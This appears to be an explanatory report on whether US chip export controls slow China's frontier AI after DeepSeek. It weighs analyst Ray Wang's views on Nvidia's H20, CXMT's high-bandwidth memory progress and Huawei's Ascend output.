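# Ray Wang on whether US export controls slow China's frontier AI after DeepSeek

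## The chip controls, DeepSeek's claims and who Ray Wang is

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them, to keep the most capable AI chips out of China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), their stated purpose is to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of rival capabilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Both came close to leading American models on many standard tests, and DeepSeek said that training V3 cost less than $6 million. People have argued ever since about whether this means the controls failed.

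Ray Wang is a semiconductor analyst whose April 2025 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, examined China's efforts to make the fast memory that AI chips need. According to the article's biographical note, Wang is based in Washington, was previously based in Taipei and Seoul, and covers the chip and AI industries of China, South Korea and Taiwan, among other subjects. Wang also writes a newsletter analysing chip companies. In its Reletter directory entry, *SemiPractice*, Wang describes covering semiconductor companies in mid-2025 at the Futurum Group, a technology research firm, and later becoming an analyst at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. This is not R "Ray" Wang of Constellation Research, who also comments on technology companies.

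Many of Wang's numbers come from supply chain checks (here, enquiries about chip packaging and testing) that outsiders cannot repeat. Wang concedes in the ChinaTalk article that scarce public data limit the precision of any outside estimate. He also thanks Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND and Sravan Kundojjala of SemiAnalysis for comments, so these analysts were already reading each other's work in the months after DeepSeek's releases.

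### Training, inference and memory

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer runs text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Both need chips that perform huge numbers of simple operations in parallel, and Nvidia designs most of the best ones. "Compute" is the amount of such calculation a developer has available. A frontier model is one at or near the best general capability of its time.

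Training and inference depend on different aspects of a chip's performance. In training, thousands of chips process large batches of text together, so the most important factors are how fast each chip calculates and how fast the chips pass results to each other. In inference, a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the hardware has to fetch parameters from memory for each token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which is 37 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Memory that supplies 4 terabytes a second can therefore support at most about 108 tokens a second for a single user, and a faster processor would not raise that limit.

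Operators ease this limit by serving many users with each fetch. But each conversation also produces intermediate results that the chip must store and reread for every new token, and the amount stored grows with the length of the text. So memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, stays important however well the operator schedules the work.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is designed for this purpose. Manufacturers stack layers of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, and place the stack right beside the processor. Its generations include HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4, each faster than the one before. Wang notes that three companies control the supply: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

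### The rules, from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes the controls, issued the first of these rules in October 2022. The rule restricted advanced processors and the equipment for making them, and it covered Nvidia's two best AI chips, the A100 and the H100. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, which linked chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The change did not affect the H800's speed at AI arithmetic.

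BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by judging chips on their total processing performance, roughly operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, and their performance density, which is that figure relative to the chip's area. The main limit on total processing performance was 4,800. The H800 and H100 both score about 15,800, so the H800's slower links no longer exempted it. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. Wang describes it as about 6.7 times weaker than the H100 in calculation but better in memory bandwidth and capacity. The 2023 limits did not count memory, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it.

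In December 2024 BIS placed China-wide controls on HBM and on the tools for advanced packaging. It also extended an older rule on foreign goods made with US technology to reach South Korean firms operating in China. It added about 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, which names parties that exporters may supply only with a licence, but left out CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker. Wang sees the memory and tool controls as complementary, with the first denying China foreign HBM and the second hindering it from making its own.

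In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration next issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant partly to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through other countries. In May, before the rule had taken full effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration had already tightened other controls in April by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its speed of connection to other chips, or both. Wang called this a ban because he thought Nvidia was unlikely to get a licence.

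That forecast held for about four months. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Chinese government then raised security concerns about the H20. Later in 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. This chip combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, and it outperforms the H20 on every measure relevant here. BIS began to review H200 applications case by case in January 2026. Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

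US export licences put few chips in Chinese data centres. In July 2026, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that more buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible. Beijing had its own import licences, and the first H200s brought in under them did not reach ByteDance and Tencent until August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Sales did pick up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that those shipments had stopped. Kress gave no reason, according to the Reuters story that Ya Libnan ran as *Nvidia stops shipping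 US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The day before, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued a rule to restrict another route, in which Chinese companies rented advanced chips in data centres abroad and so got the compute without importing anything. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from 19 November 2026 sellers need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese ultimate parent. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to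 get a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips too, though companies with US headquarters are exempt. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) predicted harm to Chinese companies that train their models in such places. The extent of the harm depends on licensing decisions that BIS has yet to make, and the rule is open to public comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "significant but contestable".

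Congress may go further. Its leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) lists them as the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the government a year to require that exported chips carry some way to check whether anyone has diverted them. As of 4 December, none of this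 was law, and Congress had not yet published the text of the defence package.

### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek's famous figure of $5.576 million for training V3 comes from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company trained the model on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. Pre-training, the long first stage in which V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the length of text that the model can handle took another 119,000, and post-training, which tunes a model to give useful answers, took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

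Spread over 2,048 chips, 2.664 million hours comes to about 54 days, which is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months. The dollar figure is less certain because it is proportional to the assumed rental price. At $3 an hour, it would be $8.4 million.

It also covers very little. DeepSeek says it left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component of a model and retrain it to see what the component contributed.) The figure is a rental price multiplied by a number of hours, so it also leaves out the salaries of the people who designed V3 and uses rent in place of the cost of owning the cluster. If an H800 sold for $30,000, 2,048 of them would cost about $61 million, excluding servers and networking. The figure also excludes the cost of training the early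 R1-type model whose reasoning DeepSeek used to improve V3 in post-training.

So $5.576 million is an estimate of what it would cost to rent chips for one successful run, by a team that already knew what to do. It is fair to compare it with the same estimate for an American model. Comparing it with an American lab's yearly budget or the price of a data centre makes DeepSeek look far cheaper than these numbers justify.

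In DeepSeek-AI's own tests, V3 performed about as well as two leading American models of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it trailed both on factual questions in English. Part of the saving came from using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, and part from calculating with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than longer ones. The engineers also had the chips exchange data while they calculated, which hid most of the delay. This matters for the argument about controls because communication between chips was where the H800 was worse than the H100.

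The choice of chip matters even more, because Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 to China until the October 2023 rule. V3 therefore shows what a capable lab could do with hardware that the first version of the controls allowed, which counts against that version. It is much weaker evidence about the later rules, because DeepSeek did not train V3 on the chips those rules left available. The November 2026 rule also makes it hard to rent a cluster like V3's abroad, since 2,048 H800s have a combined processing performance of about 32 million units, more than two and a half times the new threshold.

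R1, which followed in January 2025, shifted the argument from training to inference. It is a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, often checking and correcting itself, before it answers. This improves results on mathematics and programming problems but requires more computation at inference. If a direct answer takes 200 tokens and a reasoned one takes 5,000, the hardware has to produce 25 times as many tokens for the same question, even if the model was cheap to train. Each token requires another read from memory, so inference relies heavily on memory bandwidth and capacity. The H20, the chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, had more of both than the H100.

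## Wang on training and inference after DeepSeek

Wang has said a lot about which chips Chinese AI companies want but very little about DeepSeek. In the April 2025 ChinaTalk article, he mentions the company once, in a list of new Chinese reasoning models that includes R1 and rival models from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. He does not discuss V3 there, its training cost, or whether DeepSeek's efficient methods weaken the case for export controls. The five latest SemiPractice issues in the Reletter directory are about Micron, TSMC, ASML, Intel's partnership with Nvidia, and a speech by Alibaba's chief executive. SemiAnalysis, Wang's present employer, has published more about DeepSeek, but Bryan Shan and Dylan Patel wrote its October 2026 article on Huawei and DeepSeek, so that article does not show Wang's own view.

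Wang came closest to a statement on training in August 2025, when he was a research director at Futurum. Futurum Group (2025) had announced his appointment in June, describing him as a former independent analyst who had advised technology firms and institutional investors. Chinese officials had begun to warn companies in government-related work against using Nvidia's chips. Wang told Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, that he expected private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Moonshot to take most of the chips Nvidia sold in China. "They really need those chips to train and develop their AI," he said, and he did not believe government guidelines would stop them.

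If Chinese developers need Nvidia's chips for training, then a shortage of those chips should slow them down. Wang did not draw that conclusion in the interview or estimate any delay. Events soon went against his prediction about the guidelines. Less than two weeks later, Ren (2025), in *China Gets Closer to Finding Its Own Nvidia*, wrote that Beijing had told technology companies to stop buying the H20 and that Nvidia had reportedly halted production related to it. Wang may still have been right that Chinese developers need the chips, since companies that need a chip can still obey an order to stop buying it.

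### The April 2025 argument

Wang's fuller argument is about inference and starts from reasoning models, which he says had been raising China's demand for compute since late January 2025. An operator can choose how many tokens such a model writes per answer. Creative Strategies' *Reasoning Models and DeepSeek, Semis Implications* describes this as a knob that improves the same model's answers by letting it reason for longer. Demand for inference can therefore rise quickly even if no one trains a new model and no new users arrive.

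Inference benefits from high memory bandwidth and capacity, for the reasons given earlier. The H20 had plenty of both, and it was the most advanced foreign chip that Chinese companies could easily get. Wang puts the main domestic alternative, Huawei's Ascend 910B, roughly level with Nvidia's old A100 but at only about 40% of the H20's performance in a cluster. Chinese engineers also knew Nvidia's software well and trusted its hardware in large clusters. Wang concludes that reasoning models were a key cause of the demand for H20s.

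Wang is imprecise on an important point when he writes that buyers preferred the H20 to the H100 for "inference training". From the context he seems to mean inference, but the phrase could also describe a kind of training that relies on inference, discussed below. "Preferred" is also too strong. Chinese companies could not legally buy the H100, so a rush for H20s shows only that they preferred the H20 to the other chips available.

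In early March, Wang calculated from his supply chain checks that Nvidia was on course to ship about 1.4 million H20s in 2025. A separate calculation put 2025 shipments to China at about 600,000 by June. That would have left 800,000 for the second half of the year, so shipments would have had to speed up by about a third to meet his projection. He also estimated that China had received more than a million H20s since shipments began in the second quarter of 2024. Alongside these figures, he noted that Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba together expected to spend $31.98 billion in 2025, nearly 40% more than in 2024.

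In its article *DeepSeek Debates*, SemiAnalysis estimated that over a million H20s were produced in nine months, which agrees with Wang's figure for past shipments. This is some support for Wang, although both estimates rest on private supply chain work and a SemiAnalysis employee commented on Wang's article. Wang's projection for 2025 could not be fairly tested because the US government stopped the sales in April.

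Press reports from the time also describe a surge in H20 orders. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Adoption Reportedly Fuels NVIDIA H20 Orders, Led by Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba* (2025) cites a Reuters story that the three companies had ordered more of the chips because of DeepSeek's success. ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, which introduces a translated Chinese report, puts one Tencent order at 100,000 to 200,000 chips and says that Chinese companies had previously neglected the H20.

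But orders can rise for other reasons, and Wang himself says companies may have been buying early because they feared a ban. He also attributed a large fall in H20 orders, shown in data from mid-January, to fear of a ban. Both explanations are possible, since a company will hold back if it expects a ban before delivery and stock up if it expects one later. But if the same fear can explain both a fall and a rise, we cannot tell from the number of orders how much DeepSeek mattered. The timing supports Wang's argument a little, because R1 came out on 20 January, between the fall and the rise, whereas companies feared a ban throughout.

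Data on how heavily the chips were used after delivery would be better evidence than orders, and one figure from July 2025 casts some doubt on Wang's account. An article in the South China Morning Post's *Ray Wang* feed, which collects the newspaper's stories connected with him, cites Chinese state media as saying that only about 30% of the country's AI computing capacity was in use. That figure covers every type of chip, so it does not show that H20s were idle, but it is a reason to be careful about treating orders as a measure of use.

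### How much weaker is the H20?

For training, the most important number in Wang's comparison is that the H100 calculates 6.7 times as fast as the H20. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so the same factor applies to the 2.788 million H800-hours used to train V3. If both chips spent the same share of their time on useful work, the same run would take about 18.7 million H20-hours.

With 2,048 H20s, the number of chips in DeepSeek's cluster, training would take about 380 days instead of 57. To finish in 57 days, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s. A larger cluster has more chips to coordinate and more that can fail, which would raise that number, but a slower processor spends less of its time waiting for data, which would lower it.

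RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) uses the same factor of 6.7 and argues that DeepSeek would have had "greater difficulty" training V3 if the US government had closed the H800 loophole sooner. That seems true. But if Wang is right that China had received over a million H20s, the 13,700 in this calculation are less than 1.4% of them, and a well-funded company could have found that many. The restriction matters much more for bigger models. A training run with a hundred times V3's compute would take a million H20s about 78 days, even if one developer could get all of them and make them work together perfectly.

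For inference, by contrast, the H20 has the advantage over the H100, at least in the simplest case. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* lists the H20 with 96 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, against 80 GB and 3.4 terabytes a second for the H100. In the simplest case, a chip writes one token at a time for one user and has to read all of the model's parameters for each token. If the model has 40 GB of parameters, bandwidth limits the H20 to 100 tokens a second and the H100 to 85.

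This case suits the H20 best. Before a model can answer, though, it has to process the user's prompt, and it can work on all the prompt's tokens at once. One read of the parameters then serves thousands of tokens, so the processor's speed limits how fast this step runs. The same is true to a lesser degree when an operator serves many users in one batch.

The total processing performance scores from the 2023 rule allow a rough estimate. With 8-bit numbers, the H20's score of 2,400 means about 300 trillion operations a second, and the H100's score of 15,800 means about 1,975 trillion. A 40 GB model at 8 bits has 40 billion parameters, and each token needs about two operations per parameter. The figures below are theoretical limits that real systems fall short of.

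| Task | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 once | 18.7 million chip-hours | 2.8 million chip-hours (on H800s) |
| Reading a 10,000-token prompt | 2.7 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Writing for one user | 100 tokens a second | 85 tokens a second |
| Writing for a very large batch of users | 3,750 tokens a second | 24,700 tokens a second |

The H20's processor reaches its limit at about 38 users. The H100 catches up at about 44 users and keeps improving until about 290. This fits ChinaTalk's claim that the H20 has a 25% shorter wait between tokens at "low batch sizes".

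The table, which looks bad for Wang's argument because large operators serve users in batches, leaves out each conversation's stored intermediate results. Users in a batch cannot share these results. If each conversation has built up 1 GB of them, an H20 has room for 56 conversations alongside the model's parameters, and an H100 has room for 40. Each chip must read its whole memory to write one more token in every conversation, which takes about 24 milliseconds on either chip. The H20 then produces about 2,300 tokens a second and the H100 about 1,700.

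The H20 therefore leads again in long conversations, even with dozens of users. Reasoning models produce a lot of long text, so Wang's link between them and the H20 holds in this case. The link is weaker when prompts are long and answers short, or when the model stores less per token, as DeepSeek's own models do by compressing what they store.

Operators can also use disaggregated serving, in which one group of machines reads prompts and another writes the answers. In an article on Huawei's chip production, SemiAnalysis gives this and large batches as two ways Chinese companies have adapted to the controls. A company with a few powerful chips and many H20s could use the powerful chips to read prompts and the H20s to write answers, and the H20's slow processor would matter less.

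The line between training and inference is also less clear than it appears in the table. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning: the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, so a lab can do it on H20s and keep its faster chips for adjusting the parameters. The H20 can therefore help produce a better model even though it is poor at pre-training. This may be why Wang could recommend the chip for inference in April and say in August that Chinese companies needed Nvidia's chips to train. A rule that covered only training chips would also miss a growing part of training.

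### The dispute over banning the H20

Others drew firm policy conclusions from the same facts. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* called the chip a significant gap in the controls because of its strength at inference. Twenty former national security officials and experts made a similar case in an open letter after the Trump administration reopened sales. According to The Decoder, they called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" and warned that it would help China build autonomous weapons and surveillance systems. They also wrote that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference. The arithmetic above supports that claim for long answers and small batches, but not for inference in general.

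Nvidia rejected the letter. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says the H20 controls did not stop China's progress in AI and only weakened American economic and technological leadership. China's continued progress is weak evidence for selling the chip, because the ban lasted only a few months and, by Wang's count, Chinese companies already had more than a million H20s when it began. They could keep using those chips, so any effect on Chinese models was unlikely to show in that time.

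The stronger argument for selling is that a ban would hand the Chinese market "completely over to Huawei", as analysts at the investment firm Bernstein said in Benzinga's *Nvidia Chip Ban Won't Stop China's AI Momentum, Say Analysts*. They also said the H20 already performed well below Chinese alternatives, which seems to contradict Wang's figure of 40% for the 910B.

Wang and Bernstein may be measuring different things. Wang rates the 910B about level with the A100, which calculates roughly twice as fast as the H20. So Bernstein could be right about arithmetic on a single chip, and Wang about whole clusters, where memory, connections and software also matter. Wang does not say what task his 40% refers to, so it is hard to confirm this. Bernstein's position also has a problem. If Chinese chips were already much better, Chinese companies would have had little reason to buy H20s, and a ban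 would have handed little of the market to Chinese chipmakers.

The Trump administration preferred to keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Gordon quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as wanting to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". This works only if the Chinese government lets developers buy the products, and within weeks it was telling them not to. In The Star's *Does Trump’s Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said of the later H200 decision that limited sales would not change China's policy of replacing foreign technology.

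This dispute depends mostly on whether Chinese chips can replace the H20s that Nvidia doesn't sell. If Huawei can make enough chips, a ban deprives Nvidia of sales but does China little harm. Otherwise, Chinese companies lose compute with each H20 they can't buy, at least for now. Supporters of a ban can accept that it helps Huawei find customers and still think the ban worthwhile, because Huawei can't sell more chips than it can make.

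Both sides of the debate over export controls can quote Wang. In July 2025, after the administration announced that it would allow H20 sales again, he told Asia News Network (*China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again*) that large Chinese customers still preferred Nvidia for its memory bandwidth and software, which suggests that a ban would hurt them. In late August he told Fortune (2025) that the controls had left "a big market void" for Chinese competitors, and that Huawei and the chip manufacturer SMIC were "catching up rapidly". He called this a serious concern for Nvidia and for the US government's aim of dominating AI. Nvidia makes a similar argument, but Wang did not say that the government should lift the controls. He also blamed the controls alone for Nvidia's lost sales, although by then Washington had approved the H20 and Beijing was discouraging companies from buying it.

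The April article recommends no policy. When the administration took 15% of the proceeds from H20 sales, Wang told Gordon that this was an add-on to an earlier trade concession and a chance to raise revenue, but did not say whether it was wise. He was just as neutral about the H200 in January 2026. He told the South China Morning Post, in an article reprinted by The Star, that the decision reflected a "calibrated containment strategy" that remained debatable in Washington, and that it broadly matched the administration's policy of selling China lower-tier or downgraded chips.

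A Chinese company that gets H200s no longer has to accept slow training in return for fast inference, although the H200 ranks below Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

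## Wang on memory chips and Chinese self-sufficiency

Chinese companies that can't count on getting Nvidia's chips need Chinese ones, and the best of those need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Arguments about this often merge the claim that export controls give China a stronger motive to make its own chips and memory with the claim that they deny China the means to do it. Both can be true, but the first effect would increase Chinese production and the second would reduce it.

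In the April 2025 ChinaTalk article, Wang sees a "strategic urgency and necessity" for China to develop its own HBM and escape the US restrictions. He also gives a commercial reason. Chinese chip designers had to compete with the H20, which used HBM3, so CXMT had good cause to offer them something comparable. But he expects the controls on chipmaking tools to limit how far CXMT can develop HBM and how much it can make. He does not say whether the US restrictions do more to encourage Chinese HBM development or to limit it.

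### From six to eight years down to three or four

In December 2024, Wang compared the HBM roadmaps of CXMT and its foreign rivals and put CXMT six to eight years behind. According to reports, CXMT had started mass production of HBM2 only in the second half of that year, when the leaders were already supplying HBM3E, which is three generations newer.

By April he had lowered his estimate of the gap to about four years, because CXMT was reportedly working on HBM3 and planning to mass-produce it in 2026. Hyundai Motor Securities, a brokerage in Seoul, said that CXMT also planned to mass-produce HBM3E in 2027. The leaders had supplied HBM3E since 2024, so meeting that date would make the gap three years. Analysts at the SEMICON China trade fair in March 2025 also described HBM3E as the main target of Chinese HBM firms.

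Wang checked these plans against CXMT's ordinary DRAM. The industry calls its successive DRAM processes 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, each with finer features than the last. CXMT could already manufacture at 1y and 1z, which are good enough for HBM2E and HBM3. The consultancy TechInsights had confirmed in January that CXMT made DDR5, a current type of computer memory, at 1z. The chip was as dense as the leaders' chips in 2021 but larger, and nobody outside the company knew the yield (the share of chips that work).

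HBM3E requires memory made on the 1α or 1β process node. Manufacturers usually use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for these nodes, and export controls keep EUV machines out of China. Wang points out that Micron made its first 1α memory without EUV in 2021, so CXMT might do the same. He forecast that CXMT would mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026. He thought it was too early to make a firm prediction about its HBM3E, but considered it unlikely to reach the market by 2026.

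Wang's estimate of CXMT's lag fell from 6–8 years to 3–4, and much of that drop seems to come from a change in what he compared. The older estimate fits HBM2, which CXMT had already made, eight years after Samsung began producing it in 2016. The newer one uses products that CXMT had only planned, so each year of delay adds a year to the gap. It also treats all memory of one generation as equal, which Wang himself warns against, noting that Samsung's HBM3E had struggled for two years to pass Nvidia's tests.

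### Four obstacles

The first obstacle Wang lists for CXMT is access to tools. He thought CXMT had stockpiled enough equipment to keep going through 2026 or 2027, but the December 2024 rules covered tools for etching and for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the layers of an HBM stack. Maintenance staff from US toolmakers were also told to leave CXMT. The second obstacle is EUV, which Wang expects CXMT to need eventually. Without it, CXMT could have the same trouble with yield and chip size as SMIC.

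Third, foreign buyers can get better HBM elsewhere and have political reasons to avoid CXMT's. Finally, the US government might put CXMT on the Entity List. Wang says people in Washington had been discussing this since January. The government had not done so by September 2025, when SemiAnalysis urged the Trump administration to act immediately.

Closed foreign markets cost CXMT revenue but do little to stop China from supplying itself, since Chinese chip designers want more HBM than CXMT can make. Zakaria (2025) builds on Wang's article in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go* but is less worried than Wang about etching tools. The Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura already sell machines that can etch through-silicon vias, although the machines' advertised performance may be exaggerated.

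Zakaria expects the serious trouble to start around HBM4. Micron reached 1β without EUV, and CXMT could probably do the same. But the best HBM4 also needs an advanced logic chip at the bottom of the stack to route signals, and SMIC struggles to make such chips at an acceptable yield. If that is right, the lack of EUV does not explain CXMT's problems with HBM3, which needs only the 1z process that CXMT already has.

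### The forecasts against events

CXMT missed the date for HBM3. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites a ZDNet Korea report that the company had pushed HBM3 back to the second half of 2026 and had not ordered supplies for mass production. An industry source in that report thought mass production was unlikely at any point in 2026.

Wang's later work is consistent with this. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis article from June 2026, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) said that CXMT was still struggling to produce a stable supply of eight-layer HBM3 and had even more trouble with twelve layers. They model a yield of 35% for making the DRAM chips and 70% for stacking and packaging them, or about 25% overall.

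These numbers imply that CXMT loses more yield in making the DRAM chips than in stacking them, even though the article calls stacking the major obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield only to 35%. If CXMT made the DRAM chips at the 85% yield normal for mature 1z memory, the overall yield would be about 60%, although HBM's larger chips make 85% hard to reach. Wang and colleagues suggest that limited equipment and limited know-how are both holding CXMT back, but they do not separate the two effects. Even the leading manufacturers have cracking and heat problems with twelve-layer HBM4. So export controls probably caused some of the HBM3 delay, but not all of it.

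The June article also described a growing chance that CXMT would skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, a forecast that looks sound. At the end of August, Notebookcheck's *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips* relayed a report by The Information that CXMT had started "risk production" of HBM3E, an early run in which a manufacturer accepts poor yields while still fixing the process. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gave 2027 as a possible date for mass production, the same year as in Wang's 2025 article.

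Reuters' late-October report *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) was less favorable to CXMT than earlier reporting. It cited unnamed people who said the company had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. They put its yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. CXMT may therefore reach HBM3E on Wang's schedule, but with a product a generation behind in performance.

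Wang's estimate of the gap has not shrunk either. In July 2026 he told CNBC that CXMT was "roughly four years behind" on HBM, according to Webull's *Forget Micron And SanDisk*, which reprints a Benzinga account of the interview. That matches the more cautious of the two estimates he gave fifteen months earlier. CXMT had made progress in that time, but so had its rivals, which were now selling HBM4.

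CXMT has done much better in ordinary DRAM. Wang told CNBC that the company had about 10% of the world market by volume. Wang and colleagues expect its capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers (the silicon discs manufacturers cut into chips) a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000. Very little of this capacity goes to HBM. They estimate 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

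Export controls give Beijing a reason to want Chinese HBM, but CXMT has a good reason to hold back on making it. During the current memory shortage, CXMT earns higher margins on ordinary DRAM than on HBM and gets more than three times as many bits per wafer. The prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues therefore include government pressure in their forecast of CXMT's HBM output.

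### How memory limits Huawei

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Converted to the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

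Epoch AI identifies HBM as the main limit on Huawei's production. Its central estimate divides the 1.5 million chips by where their memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled before the controls | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

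Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. The stockpile was large because the HBM controls were announced a month before they were enforced. SemiAnalysis found that Samsung alone sent China 7 million stacks in that month. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The 950PR is Huawei's way around the shortage. It reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, less than half the H20's rate, but Huawei designed it to process prompts, which depends more on computing speed than on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI infers from the low bandwidth and a purported photograph of the chip that its memory is not HBM, but Shan and Patel (2026) tested a 950PR and list its memory as HBM in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*.

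In September 2025, four SemiAnalysis writers (Wang was not one of them) forecast that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. They expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. If Epoch AI is right, their forecast for total production was far too low. Huawei would make about 1.27 million chips even without the roughly 230,000 that Epoch attributes to smuggled memory. The writers had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models.

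Their forecast for Chinese HBM looks much closer to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips, although the kind of 950DT that Epoch AI assumes has less memory than a 910C. This agreement is weak support, because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, and the same figures appear in Wang's June article. The three sources therefore do not provide independent estimates of CXMT's HBM.

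### What DeepSeek does with Ascend chips

DeepSeek runs at least some of its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that a method for overlapping calculation with communication, tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without it. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries. It then published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

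Production code is good evidence of real use, but it does not show how many of DeepSeek's users the Ascends serve. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware. Huawei's software is also less complete than Nvidia's. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascends, found that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, has only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips.

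V4 also needs less memory for long texts. At a million tokens, its larger version stores 10% as much intermediate data as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2. This helps a company that is short of HBM, though anyone with Nvidia chips can use the same method.

The evidence on training is thinner. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported the Shenzhen government's statement that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained the larger V4 model, adjusting all of its parameters. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper, also covers post-training the V4 models on Ascends.

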